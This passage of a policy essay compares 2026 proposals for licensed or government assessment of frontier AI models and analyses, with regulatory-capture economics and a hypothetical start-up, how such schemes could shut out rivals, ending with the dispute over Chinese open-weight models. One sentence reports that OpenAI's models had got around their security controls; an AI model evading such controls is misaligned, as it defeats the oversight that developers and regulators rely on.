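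A verifier would have reasons to be both lenient and strict. The company would choose and pay it, so a strict verifier might lose a client. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result for the annual auditors of large developers, but leaves the corresponding rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department. But the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the failing and the company had not acted. The bill lists no comparable penalty for being too strict. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so they would probably worry more about losing their licence than about being sued.

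If verifiers were too harsh, incumbents would suffer first, because only very large developers need verifiers. Outsiders could face the same problem as they grew, especially if there were few verifiers, since a shortage would have much the same effect as a ban. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the shortage to a city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

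The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for verifiers. The office would count them, examine whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new ones and judge how independent they were from AI companies. It could recommend changes but not make them. The duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client, even if no other had been licensed by then. A company with only one verifier available couldn't look for a more lenient one, but it also couldn't replace one that was slow or incompetent.

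### How the government could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The suspension power would cover every developer above the computing threshold, regardless of the developer's size.

Suppose Larch had crossed the threshold and the Secretary issued a provisional order on the day of its launch. The order would take effect immediately, even if nobody had prepared a technical assessment. Larch would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show Larch the information behind the order and demonstrate that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also conduct the hearing.

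The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, so Larch might be off the market for 135 days before the government had to justify a renewal. Larch couldn't challenge the provisional order in court while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds. It could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to handle the case quickly. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the suspension would continue unless the court lifted it. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

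A company of forty people might not survive a mistaken order, even if it eventually won its challenge. Still, the bill sets deadlines, requires reasons and lets a developer go to court, while the voluntary review offers none of these protections. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

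The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said that Congress might combine the bill with related ones for a December vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Gottheimer's government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House's work on the subject, wants mandatory government review. He has said that private audits alone are not enough for the most advanced models, according to Amuse on X.

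A government agency doesn't depend on clients for income, so it lacks a private verifier's most obvious reason to be lenient. It can also use intelligence about attackers that officials wouldn't share with a contractor. But a company unhappy with a private verifier may be able to hire another, while a company with a single government reviewer would have to persuade that reviewer or go to court. Burns's four days at CAISI also show how quickly politics can affect an agency. Much would depend on whether Congress gave the reviewer its own budget, enough experts and a leader whom the president couldn't easily remove. Under Gottheimer's approach, an agency could still pay private testers for technical work and make the decision itself.

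### Anthropic's proposals from June to November

Anthropic published a framework for regulation on 10 June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A start-up with no revenue would be covered if it exceeded the computing and research spending thresholds. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on models' abilities, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

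These developers would publish a report on their risks at least every six months, tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. The evaluators could be public bodies, or private ones that the government approves and inspects. Amodei would let the government block or reverse a release only because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reported that he also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This protection matters for small developers as well as for Anthropic, which had its own reasons to fear an unfriendly government.

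In October, Anthropic followed this with a draft bill. It reportedly defined the most serious risks by levels of damage and casualties, required incident reports within 72 hours and relied on a court order to stop a model. If the government had to obtain that order first, developers would be much better protected than under the FRONTIER Act, where a model is suspended before the case reaches court. But waiting for an order would cause a delay, which could be serious if a company was about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

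Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. His five proposals, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) listed them, would:

- require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- require independent safety tests, with government power to block a model;
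- place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors;
- stop companies from advancing further unless their safety measures had kept pace.

Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed private organisations would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states set stricter rules than the federal government's. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused even if they had followed the safety rules, so a developer couldn't use a pass from a friendly assessor as a complete defence.

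That summer's break-ins exposed a gap in any scheme that tests models only before release, and the proposals on training and internal use fill it. Anthropic had started to follow some of the proposals itself. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and planned to wait 14 days before using an advanced new model in research on its successors. The law Amodei wants would make everyone wait at least four times as long. This fits his argument that a careful company needs rules that also apply to its rivals, but it also means Anthropic would give up little unless Congress acted.

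Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold such power. Le Pogam also argued that rules only the largest labs can afford would let those labs write the rules and keep others out. Amodei had raised the problem of political favouritism in June and called for protection against it, but a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days, and the published accounts describe no appeal against an extension. Representative Greg Casar also objected, but he wants stricter limits. He has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, which would leave no verdict for an assessor to give on such a model.

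### How the European Union classifies models

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model's particular characteristics mean the model poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the Commission designated a model by its own decision, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, with new reasons.

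The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A panel of independent scientists, who cannot have ties to AI developers, can alert it to a model that seems as capable as the largest ones or that poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model. The law could therefore reach Larch if Larch found a cheap way to build something dangerous, while the FRONTIER Act probably couldn't.

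Developers can still offer a model after it is classified, but they have to test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. They do most of the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and AI companies took part in the consultations on it. The Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The right to contest the classification helps a small developer most if it can afford to produce the technical evidence. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies of its weights that people have already downloaded.

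### The accord, Altman's forum and California

The White House accord of September reportedly covers only the signatories' own conduct and gives nobody a say over other companies' models. It could still affect those companies if customers came to expect them to meet the signatories' standards. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary promises, according to InfoCom.

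Altman's proposal for a US-led international forum is less developed. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that on 30 November he and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A forum might agree on such limits, but national governments would have to enforce them, so Larch's right to appeal would depend on the country it was in.

California legislators have also turned to outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new auditing or verification duties on developers. According to Trahan's office, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A state scheme that licensed auditors without requiring anyone to hire one might survive, because the bill bars only new duties on developers.

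### The schemes side by side

The table compares proposals to have government officials or licensed assessors decide which AI models are dangerous. "Not reported" means that public accounts of a proposal don't give that detail.

| Scheme | Models covered | Who writes the test | Who gives the verdict | What follows | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models that participating labs supply | CAISI | CAISI | Voluntary improvements | No formal route, but the developer can ignore the findings |
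| Voluntary 30-day review | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | The NSA and two other agencies | The director of the NSA | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | None published |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with licensed verifiers only for very large developers | The verifier, with Commerce's approval | The verifier, or the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Recommended corrections, or suspension in an emergency | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
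| Gottheimer's review | The most advanced models | Not reported | A government agency | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's June framework | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers with high revenue or spending | Not reported | Public or approved private evaluators, with the government deciding on a block | The government can block or reverse a release | Protection against arbitrary decisions, but no procedure reported |
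| Amodei's November proposals | Advanced models, including those in internal use | Not reported | Agencies or licensed private testers | A block on training or use, and a 60 to 90-day wait before building successors | Not reported |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or others that the Commission designates | Mostly the developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | The European Commission | Safety duties, fines, restriction or recall | Arguments to the Commission, then the EU's courts |

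Apart from the FRONTIER Act, the plans for new American powers are vaguest about appeals. An appeal is also less useful if the developer can't see the test. Larch could argue with the European Commission about a published computing threshold, but it would struggle to show that the NSA had misapplied one it had never seen.

### Where labs still have influence

Labs can influence a public scheme while politicians are designing it. The draft executive order that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials pressed for 14 days. The final figure of 30 days was much closer to what they wanted, though this doesn't prove that they caused the change.

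OpenAI's lobbyists have supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X. That alone isn't evidence of capture, since OpenAI is large enough to need a licensed verifier under the bill. The industry also hasn't always got what it wanted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft, and the July bill still included licensed verifiers. Anthropic has also said it will spend money to support its own proposals. Larch can write to its representative, but it is unlikely to have a lobbyist present when somebody chooses between 14 days and 90.

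Once a scheme is running, the labs gain more influence because they pay the verifiers. If six companies needed verifiers and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would have two clients and could lose half its verification income by offending one. The verifier might later assess a growing competitor of those clients, and it would know without being told which verdicts they would welcome. An agency that collected fees from developers and assigned the verifiers itself would weaken this pressure, but the FRONTIER Act lets the company choose its verifier.

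Conflicts of interest can also come through a verifier's staff. The bill would require verifiers to check that their employees and leaders are independent of the AI industry, and would apply the same conflict rules to subcontractors. Regulations would settle details such as whether an engineer on loan from OpenAI could help assess Anthropic, and how long a former employee must wait before assessing a competitor. Strict rules would exclude many of the people who know the work best. Amodei's embedded evaluators, by contrast, would be too close to the people they were judging, since they would work beside them every day and might hope to join them later.

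The labs can also learn about secret rules from experience. A company that has submitted several models to the 30-day review knows which ones counted as covered frontier models, and can estimate the threshold from its own test results. It can then plan its next release around a likely review, or adjust a model to stay just below the threshold. Larch, submitting its first model, would have no earlier decisions to learn from and might announce a launch date before discovering that it faced a 30-day review.

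## How an assessment scheme can shut out rivals

An incumbent that has worked out roughly where a secret threshold lies has an advantage over Larch, even if nobody intended it. For more than fifty years, economists have studied how rules come to favour the companies they govern. Some of their best-known work explains why a company might welcome a costly rule and why that rule may also have honest supporters.

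### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

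Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would ask for rules instead of money because a subsidy attracts new companies, which then share it, while a limit on new companies keeps the gains with the existing ones. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also expected industries to use the state against substitutes for their products, as butter producers would like to do with margarine. The public rarely resists, because each person loses too little to make it worth learning about the rules.

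Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the leading labs will prefer a licensing rule to a subsidy and will want the rule to cover open-weight models, a close substitute for what they sell. The theory also allows for favorable treatment of small companies, which have more influence in politics than their sales would give them in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for start-ups in the 2026 proposals therefore fit the theory, but a rule without exemptions would fit it too, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

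Stigler "overclaims", according to a retrospective on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, and some of his own evidence was weak. He tested whether American states licensed an occupation earlier if it had more members or was more concentrated in cities, and conceded that the results were not robust. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the more moderate view of another economist, Sam Peltzman, that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. His examples are the approval process for new drugs, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed. Peltzman's view fits AI better, since few people think the danger is only a pretext for regulating it.

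Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a company can gain from a rule that also costs it money. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs is safer, and it can work even if the competitor stays in business. A competitor with higher costs sells less or charges more, so the leading company can raise its own price or sell more. One of their examples was a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the leading company almost nothing.

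In their model, the strategy pays if

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*

where Δ*p* is the rise in the price at which the leader can sell its current output, and Δ*AC* is the rise in its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $2 to what rivals spend on each unit they sell and 20 cents to what the leader spends. If half of the rivals' increase passes into the market price, the leader gains $1 and loses 20 cents, so it is 80 cents better off on every unit. But if customers would all leave as soon as the price rose, the price couldn't rise, and the leader would simply lose its 20 cents. A free open-weight model gives customers somewhere to go, so a lab that hoped to profit from a rule would have a reason to want such models covered.

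Assessment fees don't fit this example exactly. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which rise with each sale. Larch would pay the same fee whether it had ten customers or ten thousand, so the fee wouldn't make each additional customer more expensive to serve. It could, however, lead Larch to close or deter the next company from starting.

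*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay Bruce Yandle wrote while working at the Federal Trade Commission, explains that a law that shuts out competitors can also have sincere supporters. Baptists want the law to close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it closes their competitors. The Baptists make the law respectable, and both groups get what they want. Yandle also noticed that regulators try to limit their own costs and the consequences they face for mistakes, so they like simple rules that treat everyone the same.

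Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists predicts that people who fear a catastrophe (the Baptists) and companies with a market to protect (the bootleggers) will support the same AI rule. It also predicts that officials will prefer a rule that is easy to administer, such as a fixed number of computing operations or the same waiting period for everyone, and that the rule will be hard to remove because those who gained from it will defend it. The R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, considers AI safety rules especially vulnerable to such alliances. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". One difficulty in applying it is that the head of an AI lab may both fear a catastrophe and have a market to protect.

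### The same bill for companies of different sizes

Suppose an assessment costs $5 million per model, a figure invented for illustration. That would be about 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion, but 25% for Larch if it takes in $20 million.

A fee like this can also stop companies from being founded. Suppose investors think a new model would cost $8 million to build and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $100 million. On average, they would gain $2 million. If they also had to pay $5 million for an assessment before they knew whether anyone would buy the model, they would lose $3 million on average and would probably invest elsewhere. Nobody would notice that the fee had stopped the company, because it would never have existed.

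The difference between large and small companies may be much smaller in practice. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a Tech Trenches opinion piece on Hassabis's plan, cites a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration that estimated federal rules cost companies with fewer than 20 employees $10,585 per employee, compared with $7,755 in companies with more than 500. That is 36% more, far less than the 2,350-fold difference between the percentages in my example, and Tech Trenches acknowledges that the estimates are contested. Unlike a flat fee, most rules cost more as a company grows. Most of a large bill would come from expert staff, lawyers and repeated tests, because computing time is comparatively cheap.

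Companies also need people to deal with the assessor. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people to 35 in 18 months. Thirty-five people would be almost everyone at Larch. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, warned during the debate over the EU's AI Act that a heavy enough burden could kill a company of about twenty people, which was Mistral's size at the time. He had an obvious interest in a lighter law, but a company that size can't spare many people for paperwork.

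### When a delay changes who is ahead

Models that have led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, have stayed at the top for a median of seven weeks. A 30-day wait would take up about 61% of that time. How severe a penalty this is for a developer depends on whether its rivals have to wait too.

Suppose one company finishes a model on day 0 and its competitor finishes a better one on day 49. Without a review, the first company leads for 49 days. If both have to wait 30 days, they release their models on days 30 and 79, so customers get both models a month later, but the first company still leads for 49 days. If only the first company waits, it leads for just 19 days. That could happen if the review was voluntary and the competitor declined it, or if the competitor was exempt or sold its model in another country.

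A rule that sets the same waiting period for everyone can still produce unequal waits. If an assessor can examine only one model at a time and three others are ahead of Larch's, Larch will wait 120 days instead of 30. A competitor that finished its model after Larch but had an earlier appointment could release it first. Whoever manages the queue would therefore have some power over the market, even without the power to fail a model.

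A wait of the same length is still harder on a company with only one product. If Larch spends $1 million a month on staff and servers, a month's delay costs it that much in cash. Stigler cited an estimate that the administrative costs of federal price reviews, including delay, made gas sold between American states 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within one state. A large company is more likely to be able to pass the cost of waiting on to its customers.

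### Tests that suit the incumbents' products

According to Yandle, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta in the thirteenth century that required cloth throughout the realm to have the same dimensions as theirs. Weavers elsewhere might have to replace their looms even if their cloth was excellent. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The lower limit applied to trucks that competed with the railways, although they damaged the roads no more than other trucks with the same load. Stigler considered the railways' part in these limits beyond dispute.

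An AI test can favour the incumbents in a less obvious way. Suppose an assessor gives up to 60 points for how safely a model behaves and up to 40 for monitoring customers' accounts, and requires 70 to pass. An incumbent with a mediocre model scores 38 for behaviour and 35 for monitoring, so it passes with 73. Larch's model behaves much better and scores 55, but it fails because it gets nothing for monitoring as an open-weight model.

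The incumbent could reasonably reply that anyone can train the refusals out of Larch's model, so Larch's 55 points are worth less than they seem. The assessor would have to find out how much harm each safeguard prevents, and set the points accordingly. If the incumbents' engineers chose 60 and 40 because those numbers seemed sensible, they may have excluded Larch without noticing.

Safety tests can also make the models that pass them more alike. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that developers would standardise their models to meet licensing requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete. That could hurt newcomers more than incumbents, because newcomers usually need to offer something different to win customers. Some differences between models are dangerous, though, and a safety test ought to remove those.

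### What rivals could learn

A thorough assessor will ask Larch for an unreleased model, its launch date, a description of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses. If the assessor borrows an engineer from an incumbent, that engineer may learn all of this a month before Larch's customers do. The incumbent could cut its prices the week before Larch's launch, or bring forward an announcement of its own. It could also learn which training method worked and avoid months of failed experiments. A confidentiality agreement can stop the engineer from copying documents, but he will still remember what he saw when he goes back to his old job.

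SAFA has no record from which to judge whether this would happen. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence, because each lab tested models that the other had already released. Even if nobody leaked anything, fear of a leak could lead Larch to give the assessor a less complete account of its model's weaknesses, or to refuse to send the weights. The test would then be less likely to find a real danger, so confidentiality matters for safety as well as for competition.

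Some companies can also know more about the rules than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported in September 2026 that the companies that had read the secret federal rules for reviewing frontier models were the incumbents.

### Customers who choose the safe supplier

A company can lose customers before anyone has failed its model. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software built on Larch's model and thinks there is a 10% chance that a regulator will withdraw the model within a year. Replacing it would cost $2 million, so the expected cost is $200,000. If the hospital thinks the chance is 1% for an incumbent's model, the expected cost is only $20,000. Larch would have to be $180,000 cheaper to compete, even if its model was perfectly safe and the regulator never acted.

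Placing the legal duties on customers wouldn't necessarily help Larch. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on how people use AI can also burden developers by raising the cost of adopting a model. A hospital that had to complete a long form for every AI supplier would have a reason to stay with its current one.

The best evidence about nervous customers comes from outside AI. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied what websites did when the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors to supply advertising, count visitors or show videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. The GDPR restricts this sharing and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

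The researchers chose the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, a total of more than 27,000 different sites. Software opened each site's home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the page contacted. It did this 14 times between May and December, beginning just before enforcement started.

One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline. Sites were much more likely to keep the big vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. In the same comparison for social media, 87.2% kept Facebook.

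Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share of the market:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index would be 2,500 for four companies with 25% each and 10,000 for a monopoly. For all vendors together, it rose from 146 to 171, or about 17%. For advertising it rose by 25%. Without Google and Facebook it would have fallen by 6%, so those two companies account for the increase. Fewer sites used their services than before, but their smaller competitors lost more customers.

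The increase was about the same whether or not sites used special software to ask visitors for consent. This suggests that the websites' choices drove the change, not visitors' preference for familiar names. EU regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so fear of the law seems to have been enough to change what sites did. Sites with only a few European visitors also cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because a small European audience brought in little money but still exposed the site to a fine on its worldwide revenue.

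By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, but advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The study had no proper control group, because even American sites had to follow the GDPR if they targeted Europeans. It had only one scan from before the deadline, so the researchers trust their estimate for the first week more than those for later months. They didn't observe prices and can't say whether anyone paid more. The index of 171 was very low, since American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. However, a broadly defined market can hide a company that dominates one part of it. Later research by Peukert and colleagues, using different data, also found that concentration rose and that Google played a large part.

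The study gives good reason to expect that AI customers will favour large suppliers while a new rule is unclear, but less reason to expect the effect to last. It doesn't test what happens when companies have to pay for assessments. A website can also drop one of its 14 vendors more easily than a hospital can replace its only AI supplier, so both the first reaction and the recovery might be slower in AI. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, Johnson said the findings were not an argument against privacy laws. He wanted lawmakers to consider the side effects and how to reduce them.

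### Do exemptions solve the problem?

Supporters of assessment schemes reply that small companies would be exempt. An exemption works well for a company that stays small. If Larch never has to pay for an assessment or wait for one, it avoids most of the problems described above, although customers may still wonder why nobody has tested its model.

A revenue threshold can discourage Larch from growing. Suppose a rule applies to companies with revenue of at least $500 million and costs each of them $20 million a year. A company just below the threshold that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit earns almost $50 million. If it grows just past the threshold, its profit falls to about $30 million, and it won't earn $50 million again until its revenue reaches $700 million. It may decide to stop growing, or to sell itself to an incumbent that already pays for assessments. The FRONTIER Act makes companies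 less likely to face this drop in profit, because its strictest duties apply only to those that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold.

A fixed capability threshold would also come to cover small companies as training costs fall, perhaps within a few years. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by Epoch that the efficiency of pre-training, the main stage of training a model, roughly triples every year. At that rate, if a model costs $300 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $100 million in one year, $33 million in two and $11 million in three.

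Tech Trenches doesn't make clear that a fixed computing threshold behaves differently. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁶ next year and a third of that the year after. It would soon drop below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations without becoming any less dangerous. Computing also gets cheaper, so small companies may eventually reach that threshold too, but with far more capable models than those it covers today. The number of people who work at Larch doesn't affect how useful its model would be to an attacker. A regulator who wants to protect small companies and one who wants to catch dangerous models will therefore reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold.

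Another reply is that incumbents would pay most of the costs. In dollars, this is probably true of most of the 2026 proposals, but Salop and Scheffman's argument is about who can bear the costs and how much prices would rise. An incumbent with $47 billion in revenue that spent $200 million a year on assessments would pay 40 times what Larch would pay for one assessment, but only about 0.4% of its own revenue.

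The Next Web made a similar point when OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory rules in September 2026. OpenAI wanted common testing methods, independent assessment, incident reports and tests that a model must pass before release. According to The Next Web, a well-funded frontier lab already did all of this, while a small company would have to build a department to comply. But OpenAI also asked for a duty to report promptly when a model gets around its security controls, soon after its own models had done so. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that duty. And a law that applied only to the largest developers would raise the incumbents' costs but not Larch's, which would give the incumbents a reason to ask Congress to extend it to smaller ones.

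However, a trusted assessment could help Larch sell. A hospital that has never heard of Larch may be reluctant to buy from it at any price. If a pass persuaded the hospital that the chance of a withdrawal was 2% and not 10%, the hospital's expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $40,000, and Larch could charge $160,000 more. Larch would need 32 such customers to recover a $5 million fee. An incumbent gains less from a pass because hospitals already trust it. Salop and Scheffman also recognize that a measure that raises costs can leave customers better off if it makes them value the product more. We can't judge from the GDPR study how likely this is, because the small vendors had no widely trusted certificate to show their customers.

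Larch could get this benefit from a voluntary assessment and decide for itself whether 32 hospitals were likely to care. A compulsory assessment would help more only if customers distrusted every small developer because of a few careless ones, which may well happen after a serious accident.

### Motive and effect

Debates about these schemes often focus on whether the labs are sincere. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman's fears about AI are genuine, but he thinks licensing would still be a barrier to start-ups. Tech Trenches also argues that a body which the labs fund and help to equip would favour them whether its staff were "cynics or saints". Equally, a warning about Larch's model may be true even if the lab giving it would profit from Larch's failure.

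A rule often doesn't show why it was made. Stigler compared truck weight limits in 48 American states in the early 1930s and found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as they would if officials were trying to protect the roads. Limits were also higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were long and trucks were therefore less of a threat to the railways. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Any one state's limit could have protected both a weak road and a railway's profits.

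A better question is what a rule would do to rivals and customers. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed judging a claim of exclusion by whether the rivals' disadvantage would let the accused company raise its price. By this standard, an assessment that bankrupted Larch might not harm competition much if several other companies still competed fiercely for its customers, but would harm it a great deal if Larch was the only company that kept prices down. Courts have decided similar questions about rigged industry standards.

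A lab's motives still matter when outsiders can't check its evidence. They make little difference if the lab publishes a test that anyone can repeat. But if it shows its results only to officials, they have to decide how far to trust it, and they should take into account that it sells products that compete with the models it is judging.

Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too, since investors in AI companies can gain from light rules just as incumbents can gain from heavy ones. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI laws, has promised $5 million in the race for governor of Florida. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The Next Web noted that Brockman was spending his own money and that OpenAI supported several Californian bills. Its article described the two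 positions as compatible if what mattered was which state rules passed.

Doing without rules wouldn't guarantee small companies a fair chance either. Lyons prefers to rely on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations, and praises Anthropic for holding back its Mythos model without a government order. Anthropic gave early access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defences. This may have been the safest choice, but a private company decided which others could use a powerful new tool, and a company left out had no official to appeal to.

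## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Safety is harder to separate from competition when a model that a company calls dangerous is also much cheaper than its own. OpenAI and Anthropic faced such a model on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 in a widely watched ranking of how well models write the parts of websites that users see, which The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) called a first for a Chinese model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that two other rankings put K3 second and third, and that Moonshot said it still trailed the best proprietary models. K3 cost far less to use than comparable American models. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which left eleven days for debate before anyone could download the model.

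### Warnings, accusations and an open letter

OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, but that month both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Amodei had argued for years that advanced models were dangerous if anyone could download them. OpenAI argued that misuse would be harder to prevent if powerful tools spread quickly without controls.

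Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal to regulate large developers as companies, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He described a world dominated by open models as "dystopian" because he thought AI might become public infrastructure under state control. He later said this was not OpenAI's official position. He also described how federal agencies could discourage companies from using Chinese models by issuing warnings, without a formal ban, but said this was a prediction, not a proposal.

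David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser on AI, accused the labs of using regulation to protect their market. Neves (2026) reported in *OpenAI e Anthropic pressionam por controle da IA chinesa enquanto rivais avançam* that Sacks particularly objected to turning uncertainty about the rules into a barrier for new competitors. The entrepreneur Will Manidis also accused the labs of regulatory capture. Their charge could hold even if the labs never win a ban, because the fear of one may be enough to drive customers away.

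The administration was already considering measures like those Ball had predicted. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were weighing cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations with restricted access to American exports.

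Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such models lower prices, let customers control their own data and help defenders against cyberattacks. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter does not mention China. More than 200 start-ups had already written to the administration that week to oppose an outright ban, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express.

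The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and releases open-weight models itself. Microsoft sells access to open-weight models, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Chinese ones. Many of the letter's backers also wanted to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* pointed out.

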